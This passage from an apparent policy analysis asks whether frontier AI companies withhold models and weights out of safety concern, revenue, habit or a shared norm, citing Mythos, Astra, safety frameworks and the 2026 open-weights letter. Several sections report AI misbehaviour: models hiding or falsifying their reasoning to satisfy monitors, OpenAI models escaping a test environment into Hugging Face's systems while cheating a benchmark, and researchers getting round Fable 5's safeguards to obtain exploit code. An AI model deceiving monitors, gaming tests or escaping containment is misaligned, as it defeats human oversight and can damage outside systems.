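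Those are also the two cases furthest from the original question, since one concerns a protein model and the other a company other than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. R1 and Kimi K3 did put direct pressure on those three companies, but they changed the financial incentives, the marginal risk and rivals' behaviour at the same time. In these episodes, none of the three stood to make a large profit from publishing a model that its own tests had found dangerous.

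## Restraint that cost money and restraint that cost nothing

A company that decides not to sell access to a model gives up the revenue it would have earned. Selling access while withholding the weights usually costs the company nothing and probably protects its sales. Decisions to hold back a whole model can therefore be better evidence of motive than closed weights.

If a company thinks a model is too dangerous to sell even when it can watch users and cut them off, it must think that publishing the weights would be worse. Its caution about that model is probably sincere. But it may have reached that judgement without caring what rivals do or expect, and it might treat the weights of a harmless model quite differently. The cost also counts as evidence only if the company could foresee it, and some of these decisions look far more expensive now than they did at the time.

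### Google's chatbot and image generator

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Apart from some tightly limited demonstrations, Google didn't offer the public a chatbot based on LaMDA until March 2023. Two of the engineers behind the model, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it much sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives turned them down, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

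Google lost its head start by waiting, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. But nobody at Google could have known this in 2021, and the company had strong business reasons to wait. Search and related services earned it about $149 billion that year, mostly from advertising. A chatbot that answered questions directly would leave less room for advertisements, and each answer would cost more to produce than a search result.

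Google was also worried about its reputation. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Concern about false answers is partly concern for the people they mislead, but Google would have wanted to avoid embarrassment even if nobody else came to harm. It then announced its own chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, although the technology still made things up. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. Competition had changed much more than the danger had, and waiting had looked like the profitable choice until ChatGPT took off, so LaMDA is weak evidence of costly restraint.

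Imagen, which generates images from text, is a slightly better case. When Google researchers described it in May 2022, they withheld the code and a public demo, citing misuse as one reason. They also acknowledged that some of the training data contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, which people who only wanted an excuse wouldn't usually volunteer about their own work. But Google had no image-generation business to lose, and a scandal over offensive images could have hurt it a good deal.

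In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival to Google's image generator Imagen. After that, withholding Imagen could no longer do much to prevent misuse. Google still kept the weights private, and in 2023 it began offering access to Imagen through its cloud business. Concern about harm may explain why Google withheld the model in May 2022, but it doesn't explain well why Google later sold access without publishing the weights.

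### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explains that Anthropic didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By then it had begun offering Claude to customers, after the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed.

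By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million users in two months. Anthropic may have given up the chance to own the best-known product in the industry. But OpenAI itself had introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and was surprised by its success, so Anthropic can't have expected to lose that much. Anthropic was also a very young company and may not have been ready to serve the public.

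Anthropic's decision still looks more costly than Google's. A start-up that has to keep raising money can gain a lot from a striking public demonstration, and Anthropic had no search business to protect. It published its explanation only when it was launching a product, so outsiders can't check whether the same reason was decisive a year earlier. But it would be an odd explanation to invent, because it raises the question of why Anthropic builds frontier models at all.

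If Anthropic was waiting for others to catch up, the same reason would have justified publishing the weights of that first model once open models had caught up too, but Anthropic sold access and kept them private.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it wouldn't release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for the decision. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, hadn't required the decision, so Anthropic was weighing the consequences of this particular release.

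Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the alternative. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations got the model for defensive security work, and access later widened. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

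| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or its successors |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Everyone, through Fable 5, which has strong safeguards; a few vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has fewer |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after the US government imposes export controls |
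| July 1 | Everyone again, through Fable 5; Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| November | Everyone, through Fable 5.2; vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2 |

Nobody has published a good estimate of what the restriction cost. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion in April, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). If a general release would have raised that by 5%, an illustrative figure, Anthropic gave up about $260 million in the nine weeks before it launched Fable 5. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, though he has an obvious interest in people believing this.

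### Too few chips?

The most damaging rival explanation is that Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone anyway. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the company's fears about misuse but thought it probably lacked the chips. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made the same point in the Financial Times' *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, adding that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding agent. According to *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), the company's reliability problems had made the suspicion louder by May. Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety.

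Amodei's own figures make a shortage believable. He told Chang that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. At that rate, revenue would have grown about eightyfold in a year. He thought a company with enough demand could find more computing power, but that it might take a month or two.

An Anthropic spokesperson had said at the start of May that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This can be reconciled with Amodei's figures, because the spokesperson was responding to a report about giving Mythos to some 70 more organisations, which would take far less computing power than offering it to every Claude customer.

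A chip shortage would also have made restraint cheaper. With every chip already busy, Anthropic could have served Mythos widely only by taking chips from its other models. Withholding Mythos would therefore have cost Anthropic only the difference between what Mythos and those models could earn, which might be small. Mythos's high price would have helped limit demand too. Nolan cites estimates that it could cost about five times as much as Opus, Anthropic's previous top model.

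Events from June onwards separate the two explanations better than anything the company said in April. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Once Anthropic was serving the model to everyone as Fable 5, a lack of chips could no longer explain why it kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations.

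Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the original price, but still only security teams and life scientists who have passed the company's checks can buy it. Chip shortages may well have contributed to the restriction in April, but fear of misuse much better explains the part that remains.

### Publicity and a quick release

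Withholding a model can also advertise it. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was a responsible initiative and also great for the brand, because it impressed the security chiefs of large companies. The Financial Times points out that the air of mystery also helped when investors feared that AI models were becoming interchangeable and both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell shares to the public. A model considered too dangerous to release seems different from its competitors.

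According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and immediately added that the people panicking about its implications were right. The article also describes a demonstration by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had shown off. This is a fair criticism of the bug as an advertisement, but a less convincing one of the model, because recognising one bug is much easier than finding thousands. Early partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and AISI, which had no product to promote, also measured a large jump in hacking ability.

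Willison had his own reason to take the warning seriously. A few days before the announcement, he had begun to think that the whole software industry might have to invest heavily in dealing with flaws found by AI.

Critics have a stronger point about how quickly the policy changed. On May 28, Anthropic announced that it would widely release models with comparable hacking skills within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Stratechery sympathises with cynics who dismiss such warnings as marketing.

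The two statements appear to conflict. Anthropic may have been finishing the safeguards that week, or it may have settled for something less robust than it intended. It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. It also made a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than withholding the model, by deliberately making the safeguards block many harmless requests, knowing this would annoy customers.

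Some of the restraint didn't last either. On September 1, Anthropic released updated models that intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) links the change to customers' complaints about refusals. The figures show that Anthropic was considering the cost of caution, but they don't prove that it lowered its standards, because better safeguards can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through.

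The April decision is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue when it considers a model dangerous. The sacrifice lasted nine weeks and was probably smaller than it first looked, because chips were scarce and the decision brought publicity. The decision is almost no evidence about whether a norm against releasing weights exists, because Anthropic sold Fable 5 as soon as it was satisfied with the safeguards and did not publish the weights of either version.

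### When the government decides

Only part of the Mythos restriction was Anthropic's choice. By late April the company wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, but the White House opposed the plan. The Next Web reports that officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to add customers without slowing the model for federal agencies.

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of government export controls, not as an act of restraint. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it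 shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales, but it had argued that the problem was minor. In its tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The company was making the marginal-risk argument for keeping a model on sale, not choosing to withhold one.

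OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 that summer doesn't count as voluntary restraint either, because the Trump administration asked for it (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*).

### Leaving the Chinese market

Amodei told Chang that cutting off access to its models in China had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time. If the figure is right, this may have been a larger sacrifice, relative to the company's size, than the Mythos decision.

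Anthropic's stated concern was national security, and Amodei had argued for years that China shouldn't lead in AI. But shutting out Chinese customers also makes distillation harder, so Anthropic could have hoped to recover some of the lost revenue by protecting its lead. The decision suggests that Amodei's views about China can outweigh short-term sales, but it has little bearing on what responsible developers owe one another.

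### OpenAI's Astra and the models still inside

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On August 18 it said it was also pausing some model work, and Altman acknowledged that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued goals their developers didn't intend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

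Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so it was a bad time for OpenAI to look slow by delaying a flagship model. But the delay was short. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, OpenAI was protecting its workforce as well as the public, and was responding to a norm about unsafe releases held by its own researchers. That norm could influence the company whatever Google or Anthropic did.

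Staff at both companies have since gone further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released to the public. Some employees wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new ones. The sources described models that hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

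The report is good evidence that concern about harm is widespread inside both companies, even though anonymous employees can exaggerate and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. These employees were questioning products that would make their employers, and probably themselves, a lot of money. The report is weaker evidence about executives, since several employees told Mills they feared leaders would choose profits over safety.

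OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said it would keep a finished model off the market permanently.

Keeping a model internal might cost a company less than it seems. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a company could also use its strongest model to speed up its own research. Some people Mills spoke to imagine companies keeping their best models and giving customers access only through particular products, for instance in science or business, which might be lucrative. Anthropic's spokesperson also objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", since it can do damage on the company's own systems.

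These fears are about selling access to a model. Someone who thinks even supervised access is too dangerous is very unlikely to want the weights published, and would probably object even if publishing them became profitable. So some of the people who could object to releasing a frontier model have a strong reason that doesn't depend on revenue, though that reason doesn't apply to a model from 2020.

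### Retired models

OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Anthropic still withholds those of Claude 1 and Claude 2, which it retired in 2024 and 2025. All of these models are now much weaker than ones anyone can download. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comfortably outperforms GPT-4. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day.

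Some users do want the old models. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asks the company to publish GPT-4o, a later model that it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, and calls it "the first human and emotional model". Researchers would also like some of the old models, to check earlier findings or study how models have changed.

Danger is a poor reason to withhold the weights of older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and since July 2022 anyone has been able to download BLOOM, a model of about the same size built by an international group of researchers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 for biological risk were reassuring in 2024. Developers sometimes discover dangerous abilities late, but they have had years to look for them in these two models, and an attacker would do better with a current open model.

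Lost revenue isn't a much better reason, because a free copy of Claude 1 wouldn't tempt many customers away from Claude Fable 5.2. In the release inequality, L and H are both close to zero, but G, the gain from release, is probably small as well. When all the terms are small, a minor drawback can decide whether the weights are released, and several such drawbacks are plausible.

Competitors might still learn trade secrets from the weights of Claude 1 or GPT-4. They would learn little from GPT-3's, because OpenAI described that model's design in a 2020 paper. Any secrets in GPT-4 are several years old, and Chinese developers have since published the designs of much better models.

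The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. If weights contain copies of protected works, publishing the weights could amount to distributing those copies. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while a court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion didn't store copies of Getty Images' photographs.

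Even a small legal risk could outweigh the goodwill a company would gain by publishing an old model. If publishing Claude 1 raised the chance of another loss like Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million. But this risk hasn't stopped companies with enough to gain. Meta kept publishing Llama models while authors were suing it, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in the middle of its own copyright cases.

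Old models may depend on internal software that nobody else has. Before releasing the weights, a company would have to convert the files, write instructions and run safety tests, using engineers who could be working on the next model. That is a good reason for a busy company to delay a release, but a less convincing reason never to make one, given how much these companies spend on everything else.

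Releasing an older model's weights could damage a company's reputation, because older models have weaker safeguards and people would still associate any offensive or harmful output with the company. GPT-4o is a particularly awkward case because the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025 over the model's conversations with their son. If OpenAI published the weights, people could keep running that model without the protections the company has since added to ChatGPT.

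Habit may be one reason Claude 1 stays private. "We don't publish Claude" is a simple rule, and one exception would lead people to ask for the next model. March and Olsen would expect a company to follow such a rule without reopening the argument each time. An employee who proposed publishing Claude 1 would have to persuade lawyers, security staff and executives, but nobody has to do anything to keep it private.

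### What xAI and Anthropic did with theirs

Musk's xAI also sells access to its best models, but it has published some old ones. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk described Grok 2.5 as the company's best model of the previous year and promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In April 2026, after those six months had passed, he testified that xAI still hadn't open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

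These releases show that a company can sell its current model and give away an older one without obvious harm to the business. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using it to train other models, which partly addresses xAI's evident worry about helping competitors. But Musk had an unusually strong reason to release weights. He published Grok-1 less than three weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning openness, when running an entirely closed company would have been embarrassing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable reason to release their older models quickly.

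In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, which at least leaves it able to publish them later. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It also said it was exploring ways to keep some retired models available to the public.

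Storage is therefore no obstacle, and Anthropic accepts that people may have good reasons to want its old models, but it plans to serve them from its own machines. If Anthropic thinks a model might have interests, it could also be reluctant to release copies that anyone could alter or mistreat. Anthropic didn't give this reason when it announced the commitments, and the reason would apply to Claude no matter how harmless the model was to people.

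Concern about public harm can't easily explain why Claude 1's weights are still private. The revenue explanation is only a little better. A company might not bother to publish weights if it gains nothing, but Anthropic and OpenAI spend heavily on their public image and have for years passed up the inexpensive gesture of releasing old models. A norm against publishing any weights would explain this, but OpenAI publishes the weights of other models.

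Legal caution and habit are the most likely reasons for a company to withhold an old model's weights, and neither requires it to be greedy or especially responsible. GPT-3 is the clearest example, because its design is public, its abilities are obsolete, and OpenAI can earn little more from it. A company worried only about lawsuits or embarrassment could share the weights with approved researchers, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

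## Whether the companies hold one another to closed weights

Legal caution and habit can keep a company's weights private without any involvement from its rivals, but a shared norm depends on what the companies expect of one another. It usually also depends on some penalty for breaking the rule, even if only criticism from peers. The companies' published safety policies are a good place to look for such expectations, because each company knows the others will read them.

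### What the safety frameworks commit them to

All three companies publish a framework that describes how they test models for dangerous abilities and what protections they apply if they find any. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still used it to rate Astra two weeks later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took its current form in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July.

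| Company | On weights | On rivals that do less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Releasing weights can require a new risk assessment | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google | It may accept lower security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" | Its security may be adequate if it is enough to "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" |
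| Anthropic | Developers should guard against "opportunistic theft of model weights" | Of its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Neither OpenAI nor Google rules out publishing weights. OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can make an earlier assessment out of date, and it wants its testers to consider fine-tuning the model first, since attackers could do the same. Before deploying a model that reaches its High level of danger, the company must have adequate safeguards. It describes three ways to stop malicious users: training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to people the company trusts. Publishing the weights would undermine all three, so OpenAI would struggle to justify publishing a High model.

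Google is more explicit. It acknowledges that publishing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards and use any dangerous abilities it has. For models that could add substantially to the risk of severe attacks, it recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-funded non-state groups from taking the weights. But it would accept weaker security, even for models that have reached what it calls a Critical Capability Level, if it judged that an open release would do more good than harm.

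OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, describes how the company protects "unreleased" weights with encryption, monitoring and access controls. Like the promises that seven companies made to the White House in 2023, these measures guard against theft, and a company can follow them and still publish any weights it likes.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Until February 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their chance to do safety research.

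An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will do at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.
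- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The threshold for "highly capable" is roughly that Anthropic's models can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. The appendix may therefore soon apply to real decisions.

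These promises show that Anthropic watches its rivals and expects them to watch it. They also show how little the companies trust one another. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights, which implies that they might need to now.

### Why a clause about rivals fits several motives

A company that makes a conditional promise resembles Bicchieri's norm followers, who comply as long as enough others do, but companies with quite different motives could make the same promise.

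Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million a year in lost sales. (The figures here are invented.) As long as every capable developer has similar safeguards, the company's safeguards prevent $200 million of harm and are worth $60 million to its reputation. Then a rival releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. Attackers switch to the rival's model, so the company's safeguards now prevent only $20 million of harm. Customers tired of refusals switch too, and lost sales rise to $90 million a year.

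A company that weighs harm would keep its safeguards at first, because the harm they prevent (200) exceeds their cost (50). It would drop them after its rival stopped complying, because they would then prevent less harm (20) than they cost (90). A company that cares only about profit would do the same, since its reputation is worth the original cost but not the new one. A company that follows a norm would drop them because the rival had stopped complying. All three would want a clause that let them relax their safeguards.

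The conditions attached to OpenAI's clause are more revealing. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A company that cared only about sales would prefer to match its rival and say nothing. The duty to announce the change makes most sense if OpenAI expects other people to judge it. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote these conditions for critics and regulators to read, and it can remove them when it rewrites the policy. It would be much better evidence if OpenAI kept to the conditions despite a strong commercial reason to relax its safeguards.

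Google's reasoning is harder to interpret. It says its recommended security levels will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". This is largely true, because securing one model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. But security is expensive, and the same reasoning could give a company an excuse not to pay for it before its competitors do.

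None of these clauses does much to punish a rival. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating, because the cheater would then lose the benefits of cooperation. But if Moonshot published a dangerous model and OpenAI responded by weakening its own safeguards, most of the harm would fall on the public, while Moonshot might lose a few customers to a less restrictive ChatGPT.

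On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, without waiting for others, so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. A company might go first and then ask the law to bind everyone else because it wants to start a norm or because it worries about being undercut. If OpenAI and Google feel bound by the example, they would be expected to pause too or explain why they haven't, but it is too early to tell. The pause also concerns selling access to models, not publishing their weights, which Anthropic had never done.

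### What companies criticise each other for

The releases of gpt-oss and Gemma are poor tests of whether rivals object to open weights, because neither broke any rule that the three companies have published. Both models came from closed companies, which should have been especially open to the charge of departing from a shared practice. But OpenAI had tested gpt-oss and found it below its High capability threshold, Google's framework allows open releases, and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A rival could say nothing about either release and still be consistent with these standards, and to attack them it would have to apply a stricter rule than any of the three has adopted in public.

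Amodei didn't seem to be enforcing a stricter rule. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2025, shortly before gpt-oss came out, he called open source a "red herring". He said that when a competitor released a model, he cared whether it was better than Anthropic's, not whether it was open. He was talking about competition and may have felt differently about safety, but if he had considered publishing strong weights a serious breach, he would probably have said so.

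Companies do sometimes criticise each other over safety. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, without publishing the usual safety test report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. Marks acknowledged faults in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's practices, but said they at least tested their models and wrote up the results. xAI published a report the following month, though it may have planned to anyway.

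This episode comes close to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Staff at two companies believed that their own employers and Google followed a rule of testing models and publishing the results. They expected xAI to follow it too, and publicly criticised xAI when it didn't. They worked for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but xAI wasn't taking their customers by failing to publish a safety report. The rule applies to both open and closed models.

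Amodei's complaint about DeepSeek in early 2025 was similar. He said R1 had done worse than any other model in one of Anthropic's safety tests, because nothing stopped it from producing rare information relevant to biological weapons. He didn't think the model was dangerous yet, but he urged DeepSeek to take safety more seriously. He objected more to the missing safeguards than to the published weights.

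In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Zhipu's models cost much less than Claude, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicize faults in GLM-5.3, whether or not they were real. Outsiders can look for two signs that Anthropic is enforcing a norm about weights. It should object to the release itself, not only to how Zhipu trained or protected the model, and it should be willing to make the same objection to a comparable American model, such as Muse Spark Open or Amazon's Ergo.

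### July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights it had promised to publish, made open weights an urgent political question in Washington.

American officials had been arguing about such models for some time, according to a July 20 Axios report summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation had stopped both plans, but some of them had since left, and Kimi's success strengthened those who favoured restrictions.

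Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models before the industry letter came out. These warnings are the closest the two companies have come to a common public position on weights. But OpenAI's spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national system to evaluate new models quickly.

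Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter on Friday, July 24, urging Washington not to crack down on open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that as the leading sellers of closed models they had the most to gain from a crackdown. Had nothing more happened, their absence would have looked like either a shared norm or a shared interest.

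Google and OpenAI held off signing the open letter supporting open-weight AI for one weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that both had signed by Monday. Anthropic still refused, and Amodei published his statement that day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2.

Signing the letter did not commit a company to releasing anything. The signatories asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, to provide shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed it and still kept GPT-5.6 and Gemini closed, so their signatures are not evidence of what they would do with their own best weights.

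In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signatories, including the two companies, accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and they want protections based on demonstrated harm "rather than assuming that closed systems are safer by default". A norm of closed weights depends on something close to that assumption. Companies sign letters without agreeing with every line, but one that believed responsible developers keep powerful weights private would have had good reason to hesitate before signing this one.

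An incident that month helped the letter's case. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself. Closed weights didn't prevent the harm in this case, and they hindered the investigation. But this is only one incident, and an attacker with a private copy of those OpenAI models could have done much more damage.

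Most of the visible pressure in July came from supporters of open weights. OpenAI and Google changed their minds within days, while Anthropic held out and was accused of using safety to protect its business. If the three companies had been holding one another to a norm, this would have been an obvious time for Anthropic to criticize the other two, but Amodei named neither in his statement. He agreed with much of the letter and disputed only two of its claims about safety.

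He also didn't condemn Moonshot for planning to publish K3. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Anthropic published his view that whether the weights are open is "irrelevant" to this danger. The worst case might be a model that a laboratory trains in secret and gives to the Chinese army. He accepts that open weights may make misuse more likely, but treats that as a secondary concern.

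The companies' leaders can take a joint public position on safety when they agree. Willison notes that Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the July 28 petition for tools to deliberately slow frontier development. A day earlier, Amodei had explained why Anthropic wouldn't join OpenAI in signing the letter on open weights.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks wrote on X that the closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. One of Axios' anonymous sources partly supported him, saying that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. The source didn't name the laboratories, and "allies" could cover many people, but the claim suggests that at least one closed company wanted a ban.

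Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said that it had never advocated a ban, and that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* notes that he also conceded Sacks's economic point, writing that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

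The concession makes Amodei's answer more credible, because a company seeking regulatory capture would be more likely to support a profitable ban than to explain publicly why it wouldn't work. But Anthropic gave up less by opposing the ban than it seems. Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If he is right about how much Chinese developers depend on those chips and on distillation, these measures would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors worldwide, while the ban would only have kept them out of American businesses.

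The argument started again in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge. Amodei replied to Baker on X that the effect of regulation depends on the rules, and that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn, who reported the exchange for Fortune, mostly sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small ones do.

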